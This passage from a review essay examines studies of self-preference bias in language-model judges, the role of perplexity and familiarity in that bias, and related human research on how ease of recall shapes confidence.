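The study reports 37,448 comparisons across nine datasets, with judges from several model families. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The example has almost the same ratio, since 0.05 is 11% of 0.45.

This percentage is easy to misread because the starting total counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, so even a judge that flips a coin would have a self-preference of 50%. Percentage points are clearer. Averaged over the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the study's main table, judges gave 39.5% of their vote to their own worse answers, 2.9 points more than they gave to the replacements. The difference was positive and statistically significant in 28 combinations, positive but not significant in five, and zero or negative in 21.

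The average hides large differences, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU | 67.6% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
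| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On MMLU, the excess rises steadily with the size of the Qwen judge, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. On the maths problems, only two of the eleven judges have a significant excess, and seven have a negative one. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5 72B on maths is based on only 20 wrong answers. On code, seven judges have a significant excess of 1 to 10 points. All three judges tested on translation and on truthfulness also favour their own worse answers, by 3 to 12 points.

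Better controls make self-preference much smaller but don't eliminate it. They also change which judges look most biased. Before the control, Qwen2.5 0.5B appears to be the worst on general requests, giving 49.8% of its vote to its own worse answers. But it gives about the same share to the replacements, so its excess is −0.2 points. Gemma 2 9B has a lower figure before the control, but more than half of it remains afterward.

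### Are the replacements equally bad?

The control assumes that the replacement is about as bad as the answer it replaces, but Roytburg and colleagues only require both answers to lose to the same opponent. The two answers can still differ a lot in quality, especially if they are summaries, which can lose narrowly or badly.

The negative results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may come from the quality of the replacement summaries. The researchers replaced GPT-4's losing summaries with ones by newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. If these were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would vote for them more often, and the negative excess would not show that GPT-4 is biased against itself. The two GPT judges have excesses between −18 and −23 points on both summary datasets, and leaving out these four results raises the average excess from 2.9 to 4.8 points.

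The opposite error could inflate the results for large models. Qwen2.5 72B may explain its wrong answers more convincingly than a smaller model does. As the judge, it would then favour its own wrong answer because the argument is better.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this in two ways, averaging over maths, code and MMLU. First, they kept only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. The excess was still 11.8 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Then they kept only replacements from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The excess was 3.9 points for the 32B model and 7.9 for the 72B model, with standard errors of almost 4 points. (These numbers are rough, because the averages for the original method in the same appendix table don't match the study's main table.)

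The first test is more informative because it rules out honest mistakes like the one about Sydney. Both answers make the same false claim, so a shared false belief should help them equally, and only their explanations differ. The larger Qwen models therefore seem to prefer something about how their own answers argue for a wrong conclusion. This could be familiar wording, a familiar method or just a better argument.

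A judge might also favour other models from its own family. Some of those supplied replacements, so such a preference would make the excess too small. The researchers report that leaving these models out made little difference.

They also used the entropy of the votes to measure how undecided the judges were. When a judge was undecided about its own losing answers, it tended to be undecided about the replacements too, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This fits the idea that much of the apparent bias is uncertainty about hard questions. It doesn't rule out self-preference, since a judge can be equally uncertain in both cases and still lean further toward its own answer.

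### Does reasoning make the judge fairer?

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with their control, using five judges. These are their results on MMLU, without and with reasoning.

| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
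| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% → 46.0% | +0.3 → −12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% → 68.2% | +23.3 → +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% → 48.1% | +10.3 → −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% → 69.6% | +12.9 → +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% → 69.3% | +17.1 → +10.3 |

With reasoning, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often, but the excess over the control fell for all five. Perhaps a judge that reasons works through the question again, reaches the same wrong answer and votes for any model that gave it. Reasoning would then make the judge more impartial but not more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues describe the MMLU results as a rise in self-preference, which is true of the raw votes for most judges but not of the excess.

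Results on the other tasks were mixed. The excess fell for four of the five judges on code but rose for three of the five on maths, going from −2.8 to +18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B. The tests with reasoning also covered many more wrong answers, for example 887 instead of 145 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The two columns therefore come from different sets of comparisons, and reasoning may not explain all of the change.

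### When there is no right answer

A program can't check the answers to much of what people ask chatbots. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

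Each model then judged its own answer against equally good ones. It saw every pair in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted a win only if it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they picked one answer from each pair written by two other models and measured how often the judge chose it both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. How much a model favoured its own answers was not clearly related to how good they were.

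Some of these models were poor judges in general. Yang and colleagues also gave them pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and seven of the twenty picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes the influence of a judge's taste in style or length. By their own definition, it can't. Suppose a judge makes the same choice in both orders for a share $c$ of the pairs by other models. In each of those pairs, one answer wins both times and the other loses both times. Since each answer is equally likely to be the one they picked, the baseline is

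$$\text{baseline}=\frac{c}{2}$$

whatever the judge likes. A consistent judge that loves long answers has the same baseline as an equally consistent judge that loves short ones. If the first judge also writes long answers, it will choose them often and appear to favour itself. The baseline corrects for judges that change their minds when the order changes, which is useful, but it leaves taste in the result.

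The definition of equal quality is also loose. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is more than twice the permitted difference. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers chosen to be difficult into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of the pairs. Some supposedly equal pairs therefore contain a better answer, and a judge that correctly picks it can look biased for or against its own answers.

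Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They used these to test whether judges favoured their own answers or those of related models more than the human annotators and other judges did. The judges did so in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related author, by 5.2 to 11.0 points.

Models didn't always favour their own answers or those of models in the same family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4 by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2 points, though it had shown a large excess on MMLU in the study by Roytburg and colleagues. On average, self-preference was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and smallest for safety (1.7). It may be smaller for more factual criteria, but safety is a weak test of that because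 annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. Human preferences are also an imperfect standard, since a single annotator judged each pair of answers and a colleague then reviewed the choice.

### The same answer before different judges

Instead of finding two equally good answers, researchers can keep one answer and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. All eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without knowing who had written them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer by model $j$, the measured bias of model $j$ is

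$$D_j=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j}r_{kj}-r_{jj}$$

Self-preference here is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do. The quality of the answer cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models showed the bias.

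The same data show how much of each model's preference the other judges shared. An answer with an average rank of $r$ among eight beats a fraction $(8-r)/7$ of its competitors, so dividing $D_j$ by 7 converts it to a difference in win rates. Subtracting this difference from the win rate a model gave itself leaves the win rate the other judges gave it.

| Model | Places higher | Win rate by its own ranking | Win rate by the others' rankings |
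|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred its own answers nearly as often, though the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers low, but not as low as the other judges ranked them. Counting only how often each model votes for itself would make Opus look like the most biased judge, and the Qwen models would appear to underrate themselves.

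These gaps are slightly too large for a reason that has to do with ranking itself. A judge that moves its own answer up by $x$ places pushes the other seven down by $x$ places in total, or $x/7$ each. So when judges favour themselves, they also lower everyone else's answers. If all eight do this by $x$ places on average, the measured bias is

$$x+\frac{x}{7}=\frac{8x}{7}$$

An average of 1.22 then corresponds to a true shift of about 1.07 places, so the correction is small.

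Results were less consistent for scores than for ranks. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. This can happen if a judge is strict with all answers but slightly less strict with its own. A judge's overall strictness doesn't affect ranks, because they only compare answers within that judge's list.

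The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study used five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and might have favoured answers written to fit them. When the researchers removed the criteria, the bias on a sample of 100 questions was 1.26 places. When they revealed which model had written each answer in another sample of 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges may still not have recognised their own answers, since a model may not know its own name. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

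### Taste and favouritism

Comparing judges on a fixed answer removes differences in quality, but judges can also disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose judge $k$ rates an answer $a$ according to

$$\text{rating}_{ka}=\text{quality}_a+\text{taste}_{ka}+\text{favour}\cdot[k\text{ wrote }a]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the other judges' ratings removes quality and any taste that all judges share. Longer answers ranked higher in the medical study, for instance, but if every judge likes length equally, that can't produce a difference between them. What remains is favour plus whatever is special about the judge's own taste. A model that considers cautious advice better will probably write cautious advice and then rank it highly. It would rank an equally cautious answer by another model just as highly.

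This might explain why self-preference largely disappeared when Chae and colleagues had models select ready-made sentences and judge the selections without labels. A selection still reflects the judge's taste, but it doesn't contain the judge's own phrasing or way of arguing. It might also explain why Mikhailov and colleagues found more self-preference on naturalness than on safety, since models have more freedom to differ on naturalness.

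Whether such a preference is deserved depends on the task. On MMLU, a judge that prefers a wrong answer to a right one has made an error, whatever the reason for its preference. On medical advice, a judge that disagrees with the other seven might be the one that is right. Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their comparison with physicians, so their results show that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not how far the rankings depart from good medicine.

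Differences in taste and method may also explain some of the conflicting results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own in the medical study. The first result partly depends on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rated as equal, and the second on which answers the other seven judges favoured. The newer model may also judge differently, but neither study gave both versions the same task.

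To separate taste from favouritism, a test would need answers that suit the judge's taste but come from another author. If the judge rates those answers as highly as its own, its preference must be due to the text rather than to who wrote it.

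## Do models favour their own text because it is familiar to them?

A judge model could favour its own text without recognising it as its own. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, so a judge that rewards low perplexity will favour its own answers, along with any others it finds equally predictable.

Suppose two models read the answer "Canberra is the Australian capital", and each of the five words is one token. The model that wrote the answer gives every token a probability of 0.5, and the other gives every token 0.2. The perplexities are

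$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac15\cdot 5\ln 0.5\right)=2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exp\!\left(-\tfrac15\cdot 5\ln 0.2\right)=5$$

The same text can have lower perplexity for one model than for another. If judges reward low perplexity, the first model will rate that text higher than the second will.

A model's own text is not always the most predictable to it, however. If model $p$ samples freely, the average of $-\log p$ over its own texts is its entropy, $H(p)$. Over the texts of another model $q$, the average is

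$$H(q)+D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $D$ is never negative and measures how far $q$'s writing departs from what $p$ expects. A rival that writes in stock phrases has a low $H(q)$, and $p$ may find its text more predictable than its own.

If familiarity explains self-preference, a judge should also overrate predictable text by other authors, and it should not prefer its own text to theirs when both are equally predictable. Rewording an answer to make it less predictable should lower its rating, but changing only the author's name should not affect the rating.

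### Ratings that follow perplexity

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it gave 2 had an average of 8.15. For summaries that the experts gave the same scores, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the original news article, which it was not supposed to rate, while the experts' ratings did not.

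Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how far a judge departs from human scores as text becomes more probable:

$$\text{BiasScore}=\rho\bigl(\log P(\text{text}),\ \text{model's score}-\text{human score}\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation, so 0 means no bias. GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.38 when it rated sentences written from structured data and 0.43 when it rated grammar corrections. Llama 2 13B had scores of 0.17 and 0.21. When GPT-3.5 rated the sentences written from data, its bias was larger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26), although predictability has more to do with fluency. The formula doesn't divide the log probability by the length of the text, so part of the bias could be a preference for short sentences.

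Ohi and colleagues suggested that this bias might explain self-preference. But OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they needed from GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's instead. Llama 2's probabilities predicted GPT-3.5's errors better than they predicted Llama 2's own. GPT-3.5 was probably overrating text that is predictable to language models in general. That would favour its own answers over human writing, but it would favour them over another chatbot's answers only if they were more predictable to models in general. Stureborg and colleagues also took their perplexities from a different model, an older one from OpenAI.

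### The test on chatbot answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from the Chatbot Arena dataset, each with answers by two models and a human verdict on which was better. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models, each of which had written some of the answers. A judge's score for answer A was the probability it gave to "A" divided by its total probability for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers.

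For a pair of answers numbered 0 and 1, let $Y$ be the answer people preferred, $Y'$ the one the judge preferred and $S$ the one the judge wrote. The bias is

$$P(Y'=1\mid S=1,Y=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0,Y=1)$$

The bias is how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases when people preferred its answer (94%), but in only 118 of 278 when they preferred the other one (42%), which gives a bias of 0.52. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also clearly favoured their own answers. The other five judges had biases close to zero, and three of them (OASST-Pythia, Dolly and StableLM) slightly underrated their own answers.

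A judge that flips a coin has a bias of zero on this measure, which is an improvement on counting votes. But the measure relies heavily on the human votes being right. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose its answer was actually better in 95% of them and voters picked the worse answer 8% of the time. GPT-4 would still get about 88% of the votes. A flawless judge would then agree with almost all the votes for GPT-4 but with only 38% of the votes against it, because most of those would be mistakes. The judge's measured bias would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's. The error rate is invented, but the example shows that a few mistaken votes can produce a large apparent bias in a model that usually wins.

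To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in the text, which they could not get for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the test covers only the six open models. Four of these (Koala, OASST-Pythia and both sizes of Vicuna) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

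The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, all the judges except Dolly and StableLM favoured an answer about equally whether or not they had written it. On average, each of the six models had lower perplexity for its own answers than for others'. The researchers conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for low perplexity.

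This is the most direct evidence that familiarity drives self-preference, but it doesn't cover GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias. The researchers added newer Llama models to make up for this omission. Those models' judgments also followed perplexity more than people's did, but the dataset had no human votes on answers the models had written.

The results for the small models don't fit the conclusion well either. Four judges over-rewarded predictable text and found their own text predictable, so all four should have favoured their own answers. Only Vicuna 13B and Koala clearly did. Vicuna 7B had almost no bias, and OASST-Pythia had a slightly negative one. In those two models, either the effect of familiarity was too small to matter or something else offset it.

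### Is predictable text simply better?

A good judge's ratings would also fall as perplexity rises. A model that can correctly name Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a high probability when it writes and a high rating when it judges. Garbled sentences also have high perplexity, and people dislike them too. Comparing judges with human voters removes some of this overlap between quality and low perplexity, but a judge's ratings may still justifiably track perplexity more closely than those of a voter who doesn't know the answer.

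The probability of an answer $x$ to a question $q$ has two parts, one for what the answer claims and one for how it words the claim:

$$\log p(x\mid q)=\log p(\text{claim}\mid q)+\log p(x\mid \text{claim},q)$$

If a judge rewards the first part, it is applying the same beliefs it had as the author. It might be wrong about Australia, but it would reward any author who made the same mistake. Rewarding the second part is a bias toward familiar wording, at least for factual questions. A single perplexity for the whole answer combines both parts.

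*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper about how chat training affects writing and judging, cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. This is another reason to separate predictability from quality, since a judge that always rewards more predictable text would sometimes choose the duller answer. The paper also reports that training after the text-prediction stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge. Such training could therefore increase a model's self-preference even if its judging stayed the same, because its own text would benefit more from any preference for predictability it already had.

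Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied the related question of whether judges prefer English answers only because English has lower perplexity for them. They tried to measure the perplexity of the claim alone by having the judge answer an exam question in its own style, then having GPT-4.1 rewrite the right and wrong options in that style. They calculated perplexity over the core of each answer, without the phrasing around it.

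For M-Prometheus 14B, a model built for judging, this perplexity correlated with the judge's preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for 9% to 16% of their variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English option if the alternative was in Chinese, so familiarity explained at most part of the bias. Zhou and colleagues concede that errors in their perplexity measure could make the effect of language look too large. Comparing perplexity across languages is also unreliable, since software may split the same sentence into many more tokens in one language than in another.

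### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Experiments that change perplexity while keeping the meaning fixed are better evidence than correlations. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this for retrievers, the models that rank documents in a search. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures gave text with lower perplexity, which one retriever, ANCE, rated as more relevant. Across temperatures, average perplexity and average relevance had correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets, and human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions. Because these correlations are between averages, they show little about how strongly perplexity affects the rating of a single document.

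Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Because there are only two kinds of author, the estimate amounts to a ratio of two differences:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\bar R_{\text{model}}-\bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{model}}-\bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

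Here $\bar R$ is the average relevance score and $\bar P$ the average perplexity. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant. The method assumes that a model's rewriting affects relevance only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer or better organised, the estimated effect of perplexity includes that benefit too. The temperature experiment doesn't need this assumption, but a retriever is a different kind of model from a judge that reads two answers and picks one.

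Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five language models as judges. In cases where a judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, they replaced only two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had a smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a drop in the answer's quality can't explain the whole change.

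Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop in preference to the drop in self-recognition that came with it. Lower familiarity would produce the same result. They based their edit on research into detecting machine-written text, which relies on small changes raising the perplexity of a model's own text more than that of other text. Replacing a word with a synonym can therefore make an answer both harder to recognise and less predictable, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the preference.

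When the judge instead rewrote its rival's answer in its own words, both explanations based on wording implied that self-preference should fall, because the answers now had the same style, but it increased. The researchers suggest that, without differences in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. This result counts against familiar wording as the whole explanation, but less clearly against perplexity in general, because a claim the judge considers false may remain improbable in any wording.

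Wording still seems to have some influence. In a further test, the judge wrote the reasoning for its rival's correct option, and the rival wrote the reasoning for the judge's wrong one. The three larger judges then chose the correct option, which they had originally rejected, more often. The two smaller judges chose it less often. The larger judges could have been responding to better arguments, since a large model may also write more convincing reasoning than its rivals.

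### Comparing equally predictable answers

If familiarity is the whole explanation, a judge should not prefer its own answer to an equally predictable one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with nine open-weight judges, which decided whether an output met individual requirements, such as passing a particular software test. They measured how often each judge passed its own failures and divided this by how often it passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

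They sorted the outputs by their perplexity for each judge. Among the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following instructions. Judges therefore still favoured their own code when familiarity was roughly matched, while the other two tasks showed little or no self-preference to explain. The match is only rough because a judge's own code may still be more predictable than other code in the same quarter. Results for the other three quarters are unreliable because they contained few of the judges' own outputs.

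Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges to identify their own outputs. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify. Recognition could explain this difference, although a convincing piece of faulty code might lead a judge both to identify it as its own and to pass it. If recognition is the cause, judges should also be too lenient with other models' code that they mistake for their own, but the researchers divided only the judges' own outputs this way.

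Answer length may also matter. For code, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Perplexity is an average per token, so length alone doesn't make a text more familiar, but mistakes may be harder to find in a longer program.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how much judges favour models from their own family. With the usual controls, the coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.299. When the researchers also controlled for how probable each text was to the judge, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116. Familiarity could therefore account for more than half of the preference. The 61% could be too high if related models also share beliefs about what is true, because answers that fit the judge's beliefs are more probable to it. Errors in measuring familiarity would make the figure too low.

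The control by Roytburg and colleagues gives another rough limit on the effect of familiarity, because the replacement answers would usually be less predictable to a judge than its own. If the replacement answers were as bad as the judge's own, the drop in the judge's vote includes any effect of the lost familiarity. The average drop was only 2.9 points, so a large effect is unlikely in most judges, but familiarity could explain much more in the larger judges whose votes dropped by around 20 points.

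Familiarity doesn't explain why a rating changes when only the attribution of an identical text changes. Moving an answer into the assistant turn might make its tokens more probable to the model, but the attribution would still be the cause. Familiarity also wouldn't raise ratings on every criterion, since a judge might well consider a predictable selection unoriginal. In the blind test of story ingredients, Chae and colleagues excluded the two judges that barely varied their scores and found that the rest scored their own selections 0.13 points lower on originality. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers let it differ between judges.

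### Separating familiarity from recognition and taste

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies an answer's style and the judge's later training data as influences on self-preference. Both could work through familiarity, because training on a style makes it more predictable to the judge, or through taste, because training can teach the judge to consider that style better. These explanations predict different results, but to separate them a study has to vary one factor while keeping the other fixed.

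| Test | Familiarity | Recognition | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer becomes less predictable, but the judge still claims it and its quality is the same | Rating falls | No change | No change |
| Another model's answer is just as predictable, but the judge doesn't claim it | Same advantage as its own answer | No advantage | Advantage only if it meets the judge's standards |
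| The same answer gets a different author label | No change | Rating may change | No change |

One way to run the first two tests is to have a third model reword each answer many times without changing its claim or its reasoning. Several judges would then rate every version, and the researchers would record how predictable each judge finds it and whether the judge believes it wrote it. For judge $k$ and version $a$,

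$$\text{rating}_{ka}=\text{severity}_k+\text{quality}_a+\lambda F_{ka}+\rho R_{ka}+T_{ka}$$

where $F$ is familiarity, $R$ is 1 if the judge claims the text, and $T$ is the judge's particular taste. Comparing different judges on the same version removes its quality, along with any predictability that all the judges share. Familiarity matters if $\lambda$ is above zero, and recognition matters if $\rho$ is.

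The judge's taste is the hardest factor to rule out, because a judge may like a phrase for the same reason that it would have written it. Using wrong answers to factual questions would help, especially if every version of an answer reaches the same wrong conclusion, as in one of the checks by Roytburg and colleagues. No reasonable standard of correctness would then favour one version over another, so a judge that still passed the more predictable versions more often would be responding to their wording.

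## How does ease of recall affect human confidence, and do models make the same error?

People trying to remember an answer can't check it against the truth, so they judge it by cues. One cue is processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives or recalls something. People are more confident in an answer that comes to mind at once than in one that takes ten seconds to find. This resembles the claim that models overrate text to which they assign high probability. People also show something like ownership bias, since they treat an argument differently when they believe someone else made it. People's own ideas usually come to mind easily, so separating the effects of ease and ownership requires experiments that vary one while holding the other constant.

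### Judging by what comes to mind

Researchers can test whether ease of recall creates confidence by making an answer easier to recall without making it more likely to be right. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) had people read a list of words before answering general-knowledge questions. Some of the words were correct answers, and others were related but wrong, as "Sydney" would be for a question about the capital of Australia. People gave the answers they had read, right or wrong, more often, faster and with more confidence.

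Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed a theory of how people can feel sure that they know a name they can't recall. He argued that they try to recall the name and judge by what comes to mind, such as a first letter or an association, and by how easily it does so. They can't directly check whether these fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too. Koriat rejected an older view that memory contains something like the directory of a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without opening it.

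Earlier experiments couldn't test this properly. Researchers typically asked people to judge their feeling of knowing only after a wrong answer or no answer, so people could infer from being asked that their answer was wrong. Some researchers also made people fill every blank and then counted only the correct fragments, so they couldn't measure the effect of the wrong ones.

Koriat tested 30 students on 40 strings of four consonants. The students saw each string for one second, named ink colours for 18 seconds to distract them, and then recalled as many of the letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter forfeited all the points for that string. After each attempt, the students estimated their chance of picking the string from a list of eight, and then took that test.

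| Letters reported | Average estimate | Picked the right string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 90.0% |

The estimates rose with the number of letters reported, whether or not the letters were right. Among strings with the same number of correct letters, more wrong letters went with higher estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. Two students each reported four wrong letters, and their estimates averaged 90%. Both had recalled the whole previous string.

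Even so, the estimates were good overall. They matched actual performance closely and showed no general overconfidence. Koriat's explanation is that most of what people recall is right, so the amount they recall is a useful guide even if they can't tell right from wrong. Let $C$ be the number of correct letters, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $T=C+W$ the total. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,C)=\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Cov}(C,W)\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(T,W)=\mathrm{Var}(W)+\mathrm{Cov}(C,W)$$

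The average variances were 1.08 for correct letters and 0.33 for wrong ones, and the average correlation between the two counts was −0.51, which gives a covariance of about −0.30. The total therefore has a covariance of about 0.78 with the number of correct letters and only 0.03 with the number of wrong ones, so a student who counted all the letters was in effect counting the correct ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence that wrong letters cause the feeling of knowing. Because wrong letters were penalized, students had a reason to report only letters they felt sure of. A student who felt sure for another reason would have reported more letters and given a higher estimate. The combinations of right and wrong letters also came from different students, so bolder students may account for part of the pattern. Kelley and Lindsay's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose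 which answers people had read.

If confidence depends on what comes to mind, it should be misleading on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat describes an earlier study in which he had people match foreign words with their translations. Their ratings rose with accuracy on items that most people got right, but fell with accuracy on items that most people got wrong. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), Koriat sorted general-knowledge questions by how often they prompted an answer and how often that answer was right. The feeling of knowing rose with how readily answers came, regardless of whether people later recognised the right one.

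### Easy now, forgotten later

Ease of recall can also mislead people about what they will remember. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) looked for tasks in which people are least likely to later recall the answers they retrieve most easily.

In Benjamin and colleagues' first experiment, 79 students answered 20 trivia questions, pressing a key as soon as an answer came to mind. After each answer, they estimated their chance of writing it on a blank sheet 20 minutes later, without seeing the question again. The quickest quarter of answers took 2.8 seconds on average, and the slowest quarter took 10. Students gave the quick answers higher estimates but later recalled more of the slow ones. Benjamin and colleagues explain that a long search leaves a richer memory of having searched. The blank sheet tested memory of the search, while speed mostly reflected how well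 the students knew the fact.

Benjamin and colleagues describe the relation between predicted and actual recall as negative in all their experiments. For individual answers in the first experiment, however, the correlation was −0.035, with a standard error of 0.056. That is indistinguishable from zero, so these predictions were useless but not inversely related to recall.

In the second experiment, 103 students studied six lists of 13 words. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, and most students also predicted whether they would recall each word at the end of the session. The table divides each student's words into quarters, in the order the student wrote them.

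| Order of recall | Predicted later recall | Actual later recall |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 53% | 62% |
| Third quarter | 51% | 62% |
| Last quarter | 42% | 60% |

Students tended to write down the last words on the list first, because these were still fresh, but they later forgot more of them. Their predictions for the first quarter were nearly right in absolute terms, and their largest error was underestimating how many of the hard-to-retrieve words they would remember. Ease of recall can therefore distort confidence without making people overconfident.

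The students in these two experiments determined the speed and order of their own answers, so something else could have affected both ease and predictions. In the third experiment, the researchers chose which items to test. They showed 54 students 50 lists of five word pairs and tested one pair after each list. Students recalled the last pair best on these immediate tests and worst at the end of the experiment, yet they gave it higher predictions than the middle pairs. Only students with below-median scores on the immediate tests made this mistake, which suggests that people can learn to discount ease when they know where it comes from.

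All of these judgments concern future memory. A student might expect to forget an answer and still be certain that it is correct. The experiments therefore show that people use ease as a cue when predicting what they will remember, but not that ease makes an answer seem truer.

### Ease of reading

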